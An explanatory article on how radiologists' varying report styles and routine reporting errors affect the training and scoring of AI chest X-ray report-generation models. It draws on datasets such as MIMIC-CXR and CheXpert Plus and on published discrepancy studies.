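# Radiologists' Reporting Styles and Errors as a Ceiling on AI Report Generation

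## How radiology reports are used to train and test AI models

A radiology report describes what an X-ray or scan shows and what it probably means for the patient. It is written by a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images. Hospitals store millions of these reports with the images, and for about ten years researchers have used the archives to build AI report-generation models, which take medical images, often with some clinical context, and write a draft report. To test a model, researchers keep some of the archived reports out of training, run the model on the images that go with them, and score its text by how closely it matches what the radiologist wrote.

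Radiologists write reports to help treat patients, not to train or test AI models. Two radiologists who see the same things on an image may describe them at different lengths and with different degrees of caution, and some reports are wrong. This variation and these errors may limit how good the models can get and how well anyone can measure them. Most of the evidence comes from chest X-rays, the most common imaging study in the world.

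### From request to signed report

A radiology report starts with a request. For example, an emergency doctor might order a chest X-ray to find out whether a patient with a cough has pneumonia. The American College of Radiology asks the ordering doctor to send the relevant signs and symptoms, and suggests adding a specific question to make the report more useful (*ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*).

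A technologist takes the images, usually one from the front and one from the side, and the radiologist opens them at a workstation. *MIMIC-CXR* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a large public collection of chest X-rays, describes the routine at the Boston hospital that supplied them. The radiologist has a brief text on the patient's condition, the reason for the examination and a list of earlier imaging, and can view old and new images side by side. The radiologist dictates the report while looking at the images, and voice recognition software transcribes it in real time.

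The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *CAR Standard for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2010) warns that voice recognition software is "not foolproof" and wants radiologists to proofread for typing errors, accidentally deleted words and conflicting statements. Losing the word "no", for example, can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

Some departments use templates, with fixed headings or stock sentences that the radiologist fills in or edits. Both professional bodies accept them, but most chest X-ray reports are still free text. The obstacle to wider use is largely practical. The *ESR paper on structured reporting in radiology* (2023), from the European Society of Radiology, explains that a template has to work by voice, or in some other way that lets the radiologist keep working with the images.

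The person who dictates a radiology report is often not the person who signs it. *Impact of structured reporting on interpretability of PSMA PET/CT* comes from a hospital where a resident (a doctor still in specialist training) dictated each report and two senior physicians reviewed it. *Subspecialized radiology reporting* comes from a hospital where residents may draft reports but not sign them. The signed version is final, though a radiologist can attach an addendum later. One archived report may therefore contain the wording of two or three people.

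### The parts of a report

Here is a short invented example:

> EXAMINATION: Chest X-ray, frontal and lateral views.
>
> INDICATION: 67-year-old with cough and fever for three days. Pneumonia?
>
> COMPARISON: Chest X-ray of 12 March.
>
> FINDINGS: New patchy opacity in the right lower lung. Small right pleural effusion. Left lung clear. Heart size normal, unchanged. No pneumothorax. Old healed fracture of the left sixth rib.
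>
> IMPRESSION: Right lower lung opacity, likely pneumonia, with small effusion. Suggest repeat X-ray in six weeks to confirm it has cleared.

An opacity is an area that looks whiter than it should. A pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall, and a pneumothorax is air in the same space. The indication gives the reason for the examination, and the comparison lists the earlier images the radiologist used.

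The two parts of a radiology report that matter most for AI are the findings, which describe what the radiologist observed, and the impression, which gives the conclusion drawn from those observations. "Opacity" is an observation. "Pneumonia" is a conclusion that the image alone can't confirm, because a partly collapsed piece of lung can look much the same. A fever makes pneumonia more likely. Similarly, "new" and "unchanged" depend on comparison with an earlier image.

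Much of this is optional. Another radiologist might leave out the old rib fracture, or write only "otherwise normal". The Canadian Association of Radiologists allows normal reports to be short, and lets radiologists skip the conclusion when it would only repeat a brief body. *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) found that radiologists had used section names inconsistently, and sorted their reports into as many as 11 sections. Of 187,711 reports, 187,575 had an impression but only 47,328 had a separate findings section.

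### The public collections

Most published work on chest X-rays uses a few public collections that pair each study (one examination with all its images) with one report.

- MIMIC-CXR, which Johnson and colleagues assembled, holds 377,110 images from 227,835 studies, all from patients who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2016.
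- CheXpert Plus adds the written reports to an older Stanford set of images, and covers 187,711 studies of 64,725 patients.
- IU X-ray, much smaller and long a favourite for early experiments, has 7,470 images and 3,955 reports from two hospital systems in Indiana, according to *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*.
- ReXGradient-160K, which Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2025), in *ReXGradient-160K*, introduced, has 160,000 studies of 109,487 patients from 79 sites in three US health systems.

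All four datasets are American, and MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus each come from a single institution, so a model trained on either can easily pick up one hospital's reporting habits. Those habits differ a lot. The average findings section has 102 tokens (words or pieces of words) in CheXpert Plus and 32 in ReXGradient-160K. The two teams may count tokens differently, but that is unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

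Some collections are more uniform. *A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset* covers 215,381 X-rays from intensive care wards in Aachen, Germany, with itemised and graded entries. But in their 2026 review, *Automated radiology report generation*, Huang, Islam and colleagues describe datasets with clear images and complete, accurate, standardised reports as exceedingly rare.

### Training: predicting the radiologist's next word

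Report generation grew out of image captioning, the task of writing a sentence that describes a picture. Huang and colleagues trace the first attempts to 2015 or 2016. In the classic design, one neural network processed the image and passed the result to another, which produced text word by word. Current models use the same design with much larger networks.

*A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes MAIRA-X, which Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic built from 2.4 million Mayo studies. An image encoder, first trained on X-rays without reports, turns each image into 1,369 lists of numbers, one for each small square of the picture. A small connecting network converts these into a form that a language model can process. The language model, which has 13 billion parameters, then writes the findings using the current images, the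 indication, the comparison, the previous frontal image and the previous report.

During training, the model gets the images and context of a past study, plus the opening words of the radiologist's findings, and produces a probability for every possible next word. After "Small right pleural", nearly all the probability should go to "effusion", but after "New" it should be spread more widely, since "patchy", "hazy" and "right" would all be reasonable. For every word of every training report, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the word the radiologist actually used slightly more probable. MAIRA-X went through its training reports once, because further passes brought no improvement.

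This procedure treats the radiologist's report as correct without checking it against the patient's actual condition. If the radiologist wrote "hazy" where a colleague would have written "patchy", the adjustment moves the model towards "hazy". If the radiologist overlooked an effusion, the adjustment moves the model towards leaving it out.

*MAIRA-2* (2024), the paper on the predecessor of MAIRA-X, includes an example in which both MAIRA-2 and Google's Med-Gemini wrote that a patient's breathing tube ended 4.5 cm above the carina, the point where the windpipe divides. Neither model was given any information about the scale of the image, so neither could have measured the distance. Presumably radiologists often give a figure at that point in a report, and 4.5 cm is a plausible one.

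Words such as "unchanged" cause a similar problem. A model that learns from reports full of comparisons but receives only the current image will write comparisons with scans it never received. CXR-PRO is a version of MIMIC-CXR with references to earlier examinations removed from the reports to address this problem. Sharma and colleagues instead gave MAIRA-X the earlier image and report.

Researchers also clean the archived text before they train on it. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, to sort each report into sections and remove duplicated passages and signatures. Roughly one findings section in ten had four words or fewer. These reports were from normal examinations, so on radiologists' advice the team replaced the short findings with a standard text describing clear lungs, a normal heart outline, and no pneumothorax or effusion. They discarded reports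 that amounted to "no change" and added to the findings any information that appeared only in the impression. As a result, the text that MAIRA-X learned to predict was somewhat more uniform than what the radiologists had dictated. Removing signatures, which Johnson and colleagues also did, protects privacy but removes the one label that would show whose style a report follows.

### Testing: comparison with reports held back

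Before training a model, researchers set some studies aside for testing. Sharma and colleagues divided theirs by patient, because an intensive care patient may have a dozen nearly identical reports, which would otherwise be split between the training and test sets. They tested MAIRA-X on 40,006 studies it had not trained on. Public collections usually have a fixed split, so that researchers can test different models on the same studies. *ReXrank* (2024), a public leaderboard, uses 2,347 studies from MIMIC-CXR, 590 from IU X-ray, and a private set of 10,000 from 67 US sites.

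The model writes a report for each test study, and software compares it with the radiologist's report, called the reference report. The resulting score is a reference-based metric. Some of these metrics count matching words, while others compare the medical statements in the two texts. The score also depends on which studies are included. *RadEval* (2025), a framework for this kind of scoring, dropped every report that lacked either findings or an impression. Applied to all of CheXpert Plus, that rule would leave at most about a quarter of the reports.

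Each study normally has one reference report, so one radiologist's choices set the standard. *MAIRA-1* (2023), which describes the first model in the Microsoft series, includes a normal X-ray of a patient with wires in the breastbone, which open-heart surgery usually leaves. The radiologist described the wires a little more specifically than the model did. The researchers judged the model's version "not incorrect", but a metric that counts matching words would still give it a lower score.

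### The claim about a ceiling

Nine radiologists, told to ignore style, reviewed a sample for Sharma and colleagues and found at least one error in 15% of the original reports. Sharma and colleagues concluded that this "ultimately limits the model performance". They also noted that radiologists differed in style and verbosity, which they attributed to differences in experience and skill. They said this variation made the original reports less consistent and less accurate, particularly on where tubes and catheters end and on minor or negative findings. They also had no gold-standard reports to test against.

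*Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation* (Delbrouck, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same complaint about MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus: free-form reports vary so much that it is hard for models to produce consistent text and for metrics to score it.

One of the two limits discussed here is a learning ceiling, the best performance a model can reach given the reports it was trained on. Suppose the radiologists in an archive overlook one small effusion in ten. A model that could only imitate them would overlook small effusions too. But a model might do better, since the other nine are reported and it could learn the pattern from those.

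The other is a measurement ceiling, the quality above which a test can no longer distinguish a better model from a worse one. Suppose a model reports every small effusion. In the tenth of test studies where the radiologist missed one, the metric will count the model's correct statement as a mistake. A model that missed the same effusions as the radiologist would score higher.

Flawed training reports and flawed tests need different remedies, because cleaner training reports do not fix a faulty test and even a perfect test does not improve the model. A model could surpass the radiologists it learned from without its test scores reflecting this. Style and error also need separate treatment. Reporting style, in the strict sense, leaves the clinical meaning unchanged, so "hazy" in place of "patchy" might lower a model's test score but have very little effect on what it can learn about pneumonia.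 An overlooked effusion could distort both the score and what the model learns.

The 15% figure does not show which of these is happening. It counts errors in the reports, but some of these are discrepancies, where two radiologists read the same image differently. To show that such errors limit a model, researchers would have to train on reports with more errors and on reports with fewer, then compare the results against a standard better than the reports.

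## How radiologists who agree on the findings still write different reports

Suppose two radiologists look at the same chest X-ray and agree that the heart is slightly large, there is some fluid at the base of the left lung, and everything else is normal. One writes a single line, while the other writes two paragraphs that give the depth of the fluid in centimetres and include a sentence each on the bones, the windpipe and the clear right lung. The reports differ only in style if a doctor would treat the patient the same way after reading either one, but this is often hard to judge with real pairs of reports.

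### Eight ways to vary a report

Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed list of these differences in *Reporting Practice Matters*. With help from a board-certified radiologist, they sorted the variation into four dimensions (organisation, completeness, granularity and language) and eight narrower axes. The wording below is theirs, shortened in places. Atelectasis is partial collapse of the lung, and the cardiac silhouette is the outline of the heart.

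| Dimension | Axis | One radiologist | Another radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Structure | "LUNGS: Well expanded and clear." | "The lungs are well expanded and clear." |
| Organisation | Section assignment | Gives the possible causes of an opacity in both findings and impression | Gives them only in the impression |
| Completeness | Findings scope | "Trachea is midline." "Heart size is normal." "Lungs are clear." "Bones are intact." | "Heart size is normal." "No acute abnormality." |
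| Granularity | Anatomical | "pulmonary nodule in the right upper lobe anterior segment" | "right lung pulmonary nodule" |
| Granularity | Quantitative | "Left pleural effusion measuring 4 cm in height" | "Moderate left pleural effusion" |
| Language | Terminology | "Cardiomegaly" | "Enlarged cardiac silhouette" |
| Language | Hedging | "Opacity consistent with atelectasis" | "Opacity likely represents atelectasis" |
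| Language | Negation | "No pneumothorax. No pleural effusion." | "Pleural spaces are clear." |

Real reports vary in several ways at once, and these choices are probably correlated. For example, a radiologist who leaves out normal findings is also likely to give an abnormality's location by lung rather than by segment.

Jeong and colleagues tested whether such differences are only a matter of style. They had a language model rewrite existing reports along one axis at a time, and 13 board-certified radiologists compared 480 of the rewrites with the originals. Two radiologists judged each pair, a third joined if they disagreed, and a chest specialist settled any three-way split. The radiologists rated 89.4% of the pairs as equivalent and 9.4% as differing slightly, in ways that would not change treatment. The other six pairs (1.2%) differed enough to lead a doctor to a different decision.

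That is a good result for the taxonomy, but the conditions were favourable. Jeong and colleagues had told the model to preserve the clinical meaning, and a second model rejected rewrites that changed it. Two radiologists who write independently have no such instruction, so the 1.2% is not an estimate of how often real reports differ in substance. Even with a written guide full of examples, the radiologists who rated the pairs often disagreed about whether a difference was just style, and they were unanimous on only 68.5% of the pairs.

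In the rewriting, the model could turn "4 cm" into "moderate" but could almost never do the reverse, because most of the original reports contained no measurements and it would have had to invent them. "Cardiomegaly" and "enlarged cardiac silhouette" convert freely in both directions, as do headings and prose. The language axes and the structure axis therefore come closest to style in the strict sense, though hedging is a difficult case. On the completeness and granularity axes, the shorter version loses information, and whether that matters depends on who needs the information later.

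### How much reports vary, and what predicts it

Report length varies widely between hospitals. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied emergency patients at Seoul National University Hospital. The radiologists' chest X-ray reports had a median length of five words, although two thirds of the X-rays were abnormal. The average findings section in the Stanford collection has about 100 tokens. Lim and colleagues describe Korean chest X-ray reports as typically concise and warn that their own raters may favour that style. One rater consistently marked down the language of MedGemma, a Google model whose reports had a median of 275 words. Data from a single hospital can't show how much of the Seoul reports' brevity is Korean practice and how much is local habit.

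At a French company that reads emergency scans remotely for 61 hospitals, 165 radiologists wrote 30,227 reports on abnormal CT and MRI scans of a single body region between September 2019 and February 2020. They all used the same five headings but could write freely under them. The results section averaged 97 words for CT and 104 for MRI.

Report length depended most on the part of the body scanned. Reports on blood vessels averaged 127 words, and those on bones and joints 54. Reports on scans that the emergency doctor had marked as extremely urgent averaged 117 words, against 96 for the rest, and contained slightly fewer expressions of doubt. The extra length is a little surprising, since urgent results have to go out fast. But the company requires its radiologists to phone the emergency doctor within 15 minutes for these scans, and the call may raise extra questions that they then answer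 in the report.

Who wrote the report mattered less. Women's reports averaged 106 words and men's 94. Radiologists wrote about 90 words for scans outside their own specialty and 80 for scans within it. Working conditions mattered least. Reports got shorter as a radiologist read more cases in a shift, and they were shorter at weekends and between midnight and 4 a.m., but these effects were weak. The company schedules regular breaks and protects its radiologists from phone calls, so fatigue may have a larger effect elsewhere. All these differences are small compared with the spread within each group, where the standard deviation was around 40 words. Some of that spread reflects personal style, and some arises because each radiologist read different patients' scans.

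Radiologists also differ greatly in how often they express uncertainty. Callen, Dupont and colleagues (2020), in *Between Always and Never*, searched 642,569 impressions from one academic centre for terms such as "likely", "could", "versus" and "suggestive". The 171 radiologists who signed them used at least one such term in 33.8% of reports. Individual rates ranged from 20% to 55% and varied widely even within a subspecialty. These counts are rough, since a report with a single "likely" counts the same as one full of doubts. Still, when two radiologists judged samples of the impressions, the software matched their judgments 91% and 84% of the time.

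Chest specialists used uncertainty terms in 55.0% of their reports and general radiologists in 29.5%, but this gap may reflect the type of scan rather than more cautious writing by specialists. The general service read the X-rays at this hospital, so the chest section's reports were presumably mostly on CT, which shows many more small and ambiguous findings. The general radiologists' figure is probably the better guide for chest X-rays, although it also covers X-rays of every other part of the body. Uncertainty terms appeared in 40.3% of inpatient reports and 28.0% of outpatient reports, but this difference was no longer significant after Callen and colleagues adjusted for subspecialty and the length of the impression.

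There is little evidence that experience explains these differences, although people often say it does, as Sharma and colleagues did for the Mayo Clinic reports. In the French data, junior radiologists averaged 97 words and seniors 96. Callen and colleagues found no significant link between years of experience and the use of uncertainty terms, but they could test this on only 20 radiologists, too few to rule out a moderate effect. At their hospital, trainees read the studies before the senior radiologist edits and signs the reports, so some of the wording credited to a senior may be a trainee's.

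An institution can remove part of the variation by requiring radiologists to use the same template. All 134 radiologists behind *A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset*, a German intensive care collection, did so, and they wrote an average of 1,607 reports each. At King's College Hospital in London, 17 neuroradiologists wrote 126,556 head MRI reports between 2008 and 2019, mostly as free text of five to ten sentences. *Deep learning to automate the labelling of head MRI datasets* notes that their styles differed and that this could hurt a model that classifies the reports. A group of 17 radiologists writing free text can therefore vary more than a group of 134 sharing a template, at least in how they order and phrase their reports.

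In *Corpus Characterization and Inverse Constitutional Fine-Tuning for Style-Aware Radiology Reports*, Li, Renner and colleagues (2026) tried to find distinct styles in the text of reports. They used a language model trained on clinical notes to turn each of 2,000 CheXpert Plus reports into a list of numbers, then used a program to group reports with similar numbers. They describe five reporting patterns and drew on them to fine-tune a model with a style guide.

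The five patterns are weak evidence about style. One group contains 1,529 of the 2,000 reports, and another 32 have the label −1, which this clustering program gives to items that fit no group. Of the other three groups, the largest (215 reports) is mostly about pneumothorax, pleural effusion and medical devices, and the next (117) describes findings that have not changed. Only the last group, 107 wordier reports with more discussion of clinical implications, looks like a style. The method makes this outcome likely because the numbers used to group the reports reflect what a report is about as well as how the radiologist phrased it, so two reports of a pneumothorax tend to be grouped together even if one is terse and the other is chatty.

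To isolate style, researchers would need several radiologists to report the same images in their usual way, and none of the large archives above provides this. The closest source here is *Decoding collaboration obstacles*, a small survey that asked neuroradiologists and the specialists who receive their reports to choose among four versions of a report. The radiologists disagreed with each other about the best version, and they disagreed even more with the clinicians. Of 21 radiologists, ten chose the short version, eight the standard one, and two a "contextual" one. Of 59 clinicians, 27 chose the contextual version and five the short one.

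### Where style ends

Jeong and colleagues asked their raters whether a treating physician would reach the same conclusions and decisions from either report. This is a sensible test, but it considers only the doctor treating the patient now. A surgeon might read the same report next week, and another radiologist might compare it with a new X-ray next year.

A rewrite meant to change only a report's style can also easily change its meaning. One of the example pairs that Jeong and colleagues gave their rewriting model is supposed to illustrate moving material between sections. The original findings describe the contours of the heart and the centre of the chest as "unchanged", but the alternative calls them "normal", which is a different claim because an enlarged heart can also be unchanged.

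A granuloma is a small, harmless scar that an old infection leaves in the lung. Radiologists may leave it out of a report because it often contains enough calcium to recognise at a glance and would not change treatment. Although this looks like a choice of style, the raters' guide counts omitting a minor incidental finding as a minor discrepancy and omitting a lung nodule as a major one. A granuloma is a kind of nodule, and it is minor only because the radiologist judged it old and harmless. A report that omits the granuloma also omits that judgement. If the patient moves to a hospital that does not have the old images, the next radiologist may see a nodule with no history and ask for a CT scan that a mention of the granuloma might have avoided.

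Omissions like this are routine. For *Analyzing Information Disparities across Modalities in Mortality Prediction*, a radiologist compared 40 chest X-rays with their reports and found many visible findings that the reports did not mention, including worn bones, calcium in the aorta, surgical wires and tubes. Most were trivial, but some were clinically relevant. For many of the unreported lung findings, including effusions, the report had only a phrase such as "stable findings", which is no use without the earlier report.

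Conventions on what to report also differ by body part. *Are clinically unimportant findings qualified as benign in lumbar spine imaging reports?* classed 57% of 3,598 findings in lower back imaging reports as likely unimportant.

When a report doesn't mention a granuloma, someone who has only the text can't tell whether the radiologist saw one and left it out, the radiologist missed one, or the lung never had one. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) calls this implicit uncertainty, as opposed to the explicit uncertainty that radiologists express with words like "possible".

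Many radiologists would distinguish "consistent with" from "likely represents", which Jeong and colleagues treat as the same hedge. When 142 radiologists at one institution picked a phrase for each level of confidence, 45% chose "consistent with" for complete certainty and 31% chose "most likely" for high likelihood. These were the most popular choices, but neither won a majority, so the same words presumably mean different things depending on who wrote them.

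Readers may cope better than this suggests. Health Imaging, a trade news site, describes a survey in which 42 emergency physicians and 32 radiologists matched phrases to probabilities, from under 10% to over 90%. The two groups largely agreed on the meaning of 17 of the 18 phrases. The survey was small and covered a single centre, and individuals can disagree a lot even when group averages are similar.

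A difference in wording matters when it changes what the doctor does next. MIT News gives the example of pneumonia, where "possible" may lead to a follow-up scan and "likely" to immediate treatment, so the choice between them is clearly not a matter of style. "Likely pneumonia" and "consistent with pneumonia" will usually get the patient the same antibiotics, so that choice is harmless. With cancer, the choice could affect care. A doctor might begin treatment on "consistent with metastases" but want a biopsy first after reading "likely metastases", even if the two radiologists were equally sure.

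Whether to include a measurement is less often a matter of style than the raters' guide implies. The guide treats a precise figure and a word like "moderate" as equivalent, which seems right for a pleural effusion that a doctor is going to drain anyway, but wrong for a lung nodule. Guidelines for nodules found on CT tie the follow-up to their size, and growth is a warning sign for cancer. A doctor who reads only "small nodule" can't apply the guideline, and the next radiologist has no baseline in the report. That radiologist can measure the nodule on the old scan, if the hospital still has access to it, but a family doctor with only the text cannot. In another of Jeong and colleagues' pairs, one version gives a pneumothorax as 2.4 cm, down from 2.9 cm the day before, and the other describes it only as "minimally decreased". The second version is enough for that day's decision, but somebody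 will want the number the next day. Anatomical detail also matters more to some readers than others. "Thoracic compression fracture" is enough for a doctor who is worried about pneumonia, but a spine surgeon needs to know which vertebra.

When an examination is normal, a radiologist may write "no acute abnormality" or list the normal structures. Mehta, Assimacopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Opinions, Views, and Expectations Concerning the Radiology Report*, surveyed a medical group in South Dakota. Of 103 clinicians, 73 agreed that the impression for a simple normal examination can be just "Normal chest x-ray", as did six of the seven radiologists who replied. But 65 of the clinicians and three of the radiologists also agreed that if a report does not mention an organ, the radiologist has not looked at it closely. Only 12% of the clinicians invited took part, so the exact shares don't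 mean much. Still, many readers take a list of normal structures as evidence that the radiologist checked them.

The two versions also make slightly different claims. "No acute abnormality" can be true of a patient with emphysema or an old fracture, while "bones are intact" rules out the fracture. The reason for the examination matters too. If a doctor orders an X-ray after a lung biopsy to look for a pneumothorax, "no pneumothorax" answers the question better than a general statement that nothing is wrong. Jeong and colleagues give "No evidence of intraabdominal free air" and "Visualized upper abdomen is normal" as different terminology for one finding. But free air under the diaphragm can mean a perforated bowel, and a surgeon who had asked about it would probably phone the radiologist if the report said only that the upper abdomen was normal.

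Finally, some reports that seem to differ only in completeness actually disagree about the findings. Suppose one report mentions a mildly enlarged heart and another, on the same X-ray, does not. The second radiologist may consider the heart normal, or may have noticed the enlargement and thought it not worth mentioning. The latter could partly explain why the very short reports in Seoul mentioned an enlarged heart in only 16 of the 75 patients whose CT showed one.

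In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, panels of three radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays for six findings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between individual readers was 0.51 for an enlarged heart and 0.23 for oedema, which is excess fluid in the lungs. For both findings, they disagreed mainly about where normal stops and abnormal begins. Two radiologists who see the same outline but set that threshold differently disagree on the findings, even if their reports look similar. This is a discrepancy, and one of them may be wrong.

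## How often routine reports contain errors

Showing that a report is wrong, and not just different from what a colleague would have written, takes more than a second opinion. Surgery, an autopsy or a later scan sometimes provides stronger evidence, but researchers usually just compare one radiologist's reading with another's. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) argues that many supposed errors are reasonable differences between conscientious radiologists and are better called "discrepancies". The paper also gives a common working definition of an error as a reading that departs substantially from the consensus of the radiologist's peers. This definition is still open to argument, because the peers can all be wrong and someone has to decide what counts as substantial.

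Most published "error rates" are discrepancy rates. They range from a few per cent to more than 30%, largely because researchers choose different examinations, second readers and thresholds for which discrepancies matter.

### Missed findings, misinterpretations and mistakes in the text

If a radiologist overlooks a lung nodule, the error is a missed finding. Reporting the nodule as an old scar when it is a cancer is a misinterpretation. A radiologist can also see the nodule and judge it correctly, but sign a report that puts it in the wrong lung.

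Missed findings make up 60–80% of radiologists' errors of interpretation, according to Brady, and findings that were seen but misinterpreted make up 20–40%. A radiologist can miss something without being careless. Brady describes an experiment in which Harvard researchers asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for nodules on lung CT scans. In the last scan, the researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it.

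Brady also reports a classification of 1,269 errors that radiologists at a US Army medical centre discussed at conferences on problem cases over eight years. In 42% of them, the radiologist did not report a visible abnormality. In another 22%, the radiologist found one abnormality and stopped looking for others. In only 9%, the radiologist noticed an abnormality but reasoned wrongly about it. These cases were chosen for discussion, so the shares may be different among all errors.

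In 6% of the Army cases, the radiologist had relied too much on the previous report and repeated its mistake. An archive can therefore contain a series of reports on one intensive care patient that all repeat a single oversight but look like independent confirmation of each other.

Errors in the text include a wrong side, a dropped or misheard word, a wrong unit, and an impression that contradicts the findings. Without the image, a reader can catch only these errors, and only when the report is inconsistent. If a radiologist dictates "left" for "right" throughout, the text looks correct.

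### Why both 3–5% and 30% can be right

Researchers often cite error rates of 3–5% for the examinations radiologists read in daily work and about 30% for old examinations that are reviewed again. Brady takes both figures from Leonard Berlin, a radiologist who has published widely on the subject. At a 4% error rate, the world's roughly one billion examinations a year would produce about 40 million errors.

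The higher figure is six to ten times the lower one, and much of the gap probably comes from their different denominators. Suppose a department reads 1,000 examinations, 100 of which show an important abnormality, and its radiologists miss 30 of those. They have made an error in 3% of all examinations and in 30% of the abnormal ones.

Brady does not offer this explanation himself, but several of the studies he lists fit it:

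| What researchers examined | Counted out of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier chest X-rays of patients later diagnosed with lung cancer (1981) | Patients with cancer | 40% had a visible lesion that nobody reported |
| Chest X-rays of patients with lung cancer (1999) | Patients with cancer | 19% missed |
| X-rays of the bowel after a barium enema (1990 and 1994) | Visible lesions | Average reader missed 30% |
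| Emergency X-rays read by two radiologists (1999) | All X-rays | Major disagreement in 5–9%, or an estimated 3–6% error rate for each reader |
| CT and MRI of the nervous system, reread by specialists (2007) | All scans | 13% major and 21% minor discrepancies |
| CT of cancer patients, reread (2008) | All scans | 31–37% discordant |

Error rates were 19–40% in the studies that counted only patients with cancer or only visible lesions. The rate was close to Berlin's 3–5% in the study of ordinary emergency X-rays, most of which were presumably normal.

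The two CT studies counted every scan and still found discrepancies in about a third, so they need another explanation. Nearly every scan of a cancer patient shows something abnormal, so counting all scans is almost the same as counting only abnormal ones. These scans also contain far more to describe and measure than a chest X-ray. In the 2007 study, the second readers were specialists checking the work of general radiologists, and specialists will naturally find more to correct.

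Hindsight raises retrospective error rates further. In one study, radiologists reread the earlier mammograms of women later diagnosed with breast cancer. They found signs of cancer in 41% when they didn't know the outcome and in 75% when they did. Many apparent misses are therefore findings that most radiologists would not have reported at the time.

For chest X-rays, the miss rate also depends heavily on the finding. According to *AI improves chest x-ray interpretation in real-world study*, a trade news report from AuntMinnie, radiologists working without AI detected 89% of pleural effusions, 67% of pneumonias and 57% of lung nodules. If one X-ray in 20 showed a nodule, an archive could omit 43% of the nodules and still be correct about nodules in about 98% of its reports.

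### What a second reader changes overnight

With very little extra work, hospitals can measure how often preliminary and final reports differ. At night, an on-call radiologist, often a resident, reads urgent scans and writes a preliminary report, which the emergency doctors act on. The next day, a senior radiologist checks the images and signs the final version.

Storjohann, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks*, compared preliminary and final versions of 7,209 CT reports from 21 months at a university hospital in Greifswald, Germany. Residents had written 69% of the preliminary reports and qualified radiologists the rest. Senior radiologists changed 16.9% of them. Two radiologists with more than 20 years' experience then graded the changes and judged that 6.0% of all the reports had a clinically important difference. This rate was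 almost the same for scans sent in from smaller hospitals (5.8%) as for the hospital's own (6.1%). Storjohann and colleagues had expected more changes in the scans from smaller hospitals, where the radiologist had no earlier images and could not talk to the patient.

*Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* (Vijayakumar, Rama Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,250 preliminary and final CT reports from a teaching hospital in Pondicherry, India, and found discrepancies in 14%, with 6% serious enough to change the diagnosis or treatment. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) examined 993 overnight CT and MRI scans from three weeks in Nottingham, England, and found discrepancies in 14.5%. The researchers thought 5.6% could have altered the patient's management.

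In studies at three hospitals in three countries, with different staff and grading scales, senior radiologists overruled about 6% of urgent readings made out of hours. The agreement is impressive, but the studies share one design, which measures only how often senior radiologists overrule such readings.

The types of discrepancy also agree with Brady's breakdown. Of the 56 discrepancies in Nottingham that could have changed management, the resident had not mentioned the finding in 45 and had misjudged it in 11. In Pondicherry, 63% of all discrepancies were findings that the preliminary report had missed or understated. The other 37% were overcalls (abnormalities that the senior radiologist did not confirm), which are easy to overlook because discussions of error tend to focus on missed disease.

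All three studies use the final report as the standard, so the senior radiologist is right by definition. Storjohann and colleagues could not check the outcomes because data protection rules required them to delete the patients' identities. Dean and colleagues followed up patients for two years, but only in cases where the two radiologists differed. They found no documented harm, which they think may reflect the prompt checks the next morning. If both radiologists had overlooked the same tumour, the case would have counted as agreement and would not have been followed up.

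The public collections used to train report-generation models mostly contain final reports, in which a senior radiologist has already corrected the 6%. The remaining errors are ones the senior radiologist missed, introduced, or kept from the resident's draft. Comparing drafts with final reports cannot show how many there are. A senior radiologist who starts from a resident's text may be less likely to notice what it leaves out, just as the Army radiologists sometimes trusted an earlier report too much.

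### Peer review of signed reports

Peer review, in which a second radiologist checks a report that the first has already signed, gives a better estimate for archived reports. Many American departments use RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's scoring system. A score of 1 means the reviewer agrees with the report, 2 means an understandable miss, and 3 means a miss that a radiologist should avoid most of the time. For scores of 2 and 3, the reviewer can also mark whether the discrepancy is likely to matter clinically.

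The largest recent figures come from Aidoc, a company that makes AI for medical imaging. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), the company had specialist radiologists grade more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray reports on a scale adapted from RADPEER. Some of the reporting radiologists had used First Read, Aidoc's investigational report-drafting tool, and the reviewers did not know which.

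The reviewers found discrepancies that were likely to matter in 4.4% of CT reports and 4.8% of chest X-ray reports written without First Read, compared with 2.4% and 3.3% of those written with it. When minor discrepancies are included, the rates without First Read rise to 5.5% for CT and 6.1% for chest X-rays.

The results are preliminary and come from the vendor, which has an interest in a large gap between the two groups. If radiologists used the tool more on easier cases, or if more careful radiologists adopted it sooner, some of the improvement would not be due to the AI. These concerns apply less to the rates without AI, though the company also benefits from a high baseline. Those rates fall within Berlin's 3–5% and are for signed reports, not overnight drafts. A reasonable working estimate is therefore that 4–5% of reports contain a discrepancy that another radiologist would consider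 important.

The figure is rough because reviewers do not grade consistently. Brady cites research showing that reviewers vary markedly in the RADPEER scores they assign to the same discrepancies. In 2014 the Royal College of Radiologists, the British professional body, called the grading of errors "unreliable or subjective". A reviewer who reads the first radiologist's report before looking closely at the images may also be inclined to accept it, which would lower the rate.

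### Mistakes in the text

Brady's department once issued a verified report on an X-ray of a big toe with the name of a quite different body part in the middle of the diagnosis. He assumes that voice recognition software caused the error. Such software has led to more errors than the old system, in which typists transcribed radiologists' dictation.

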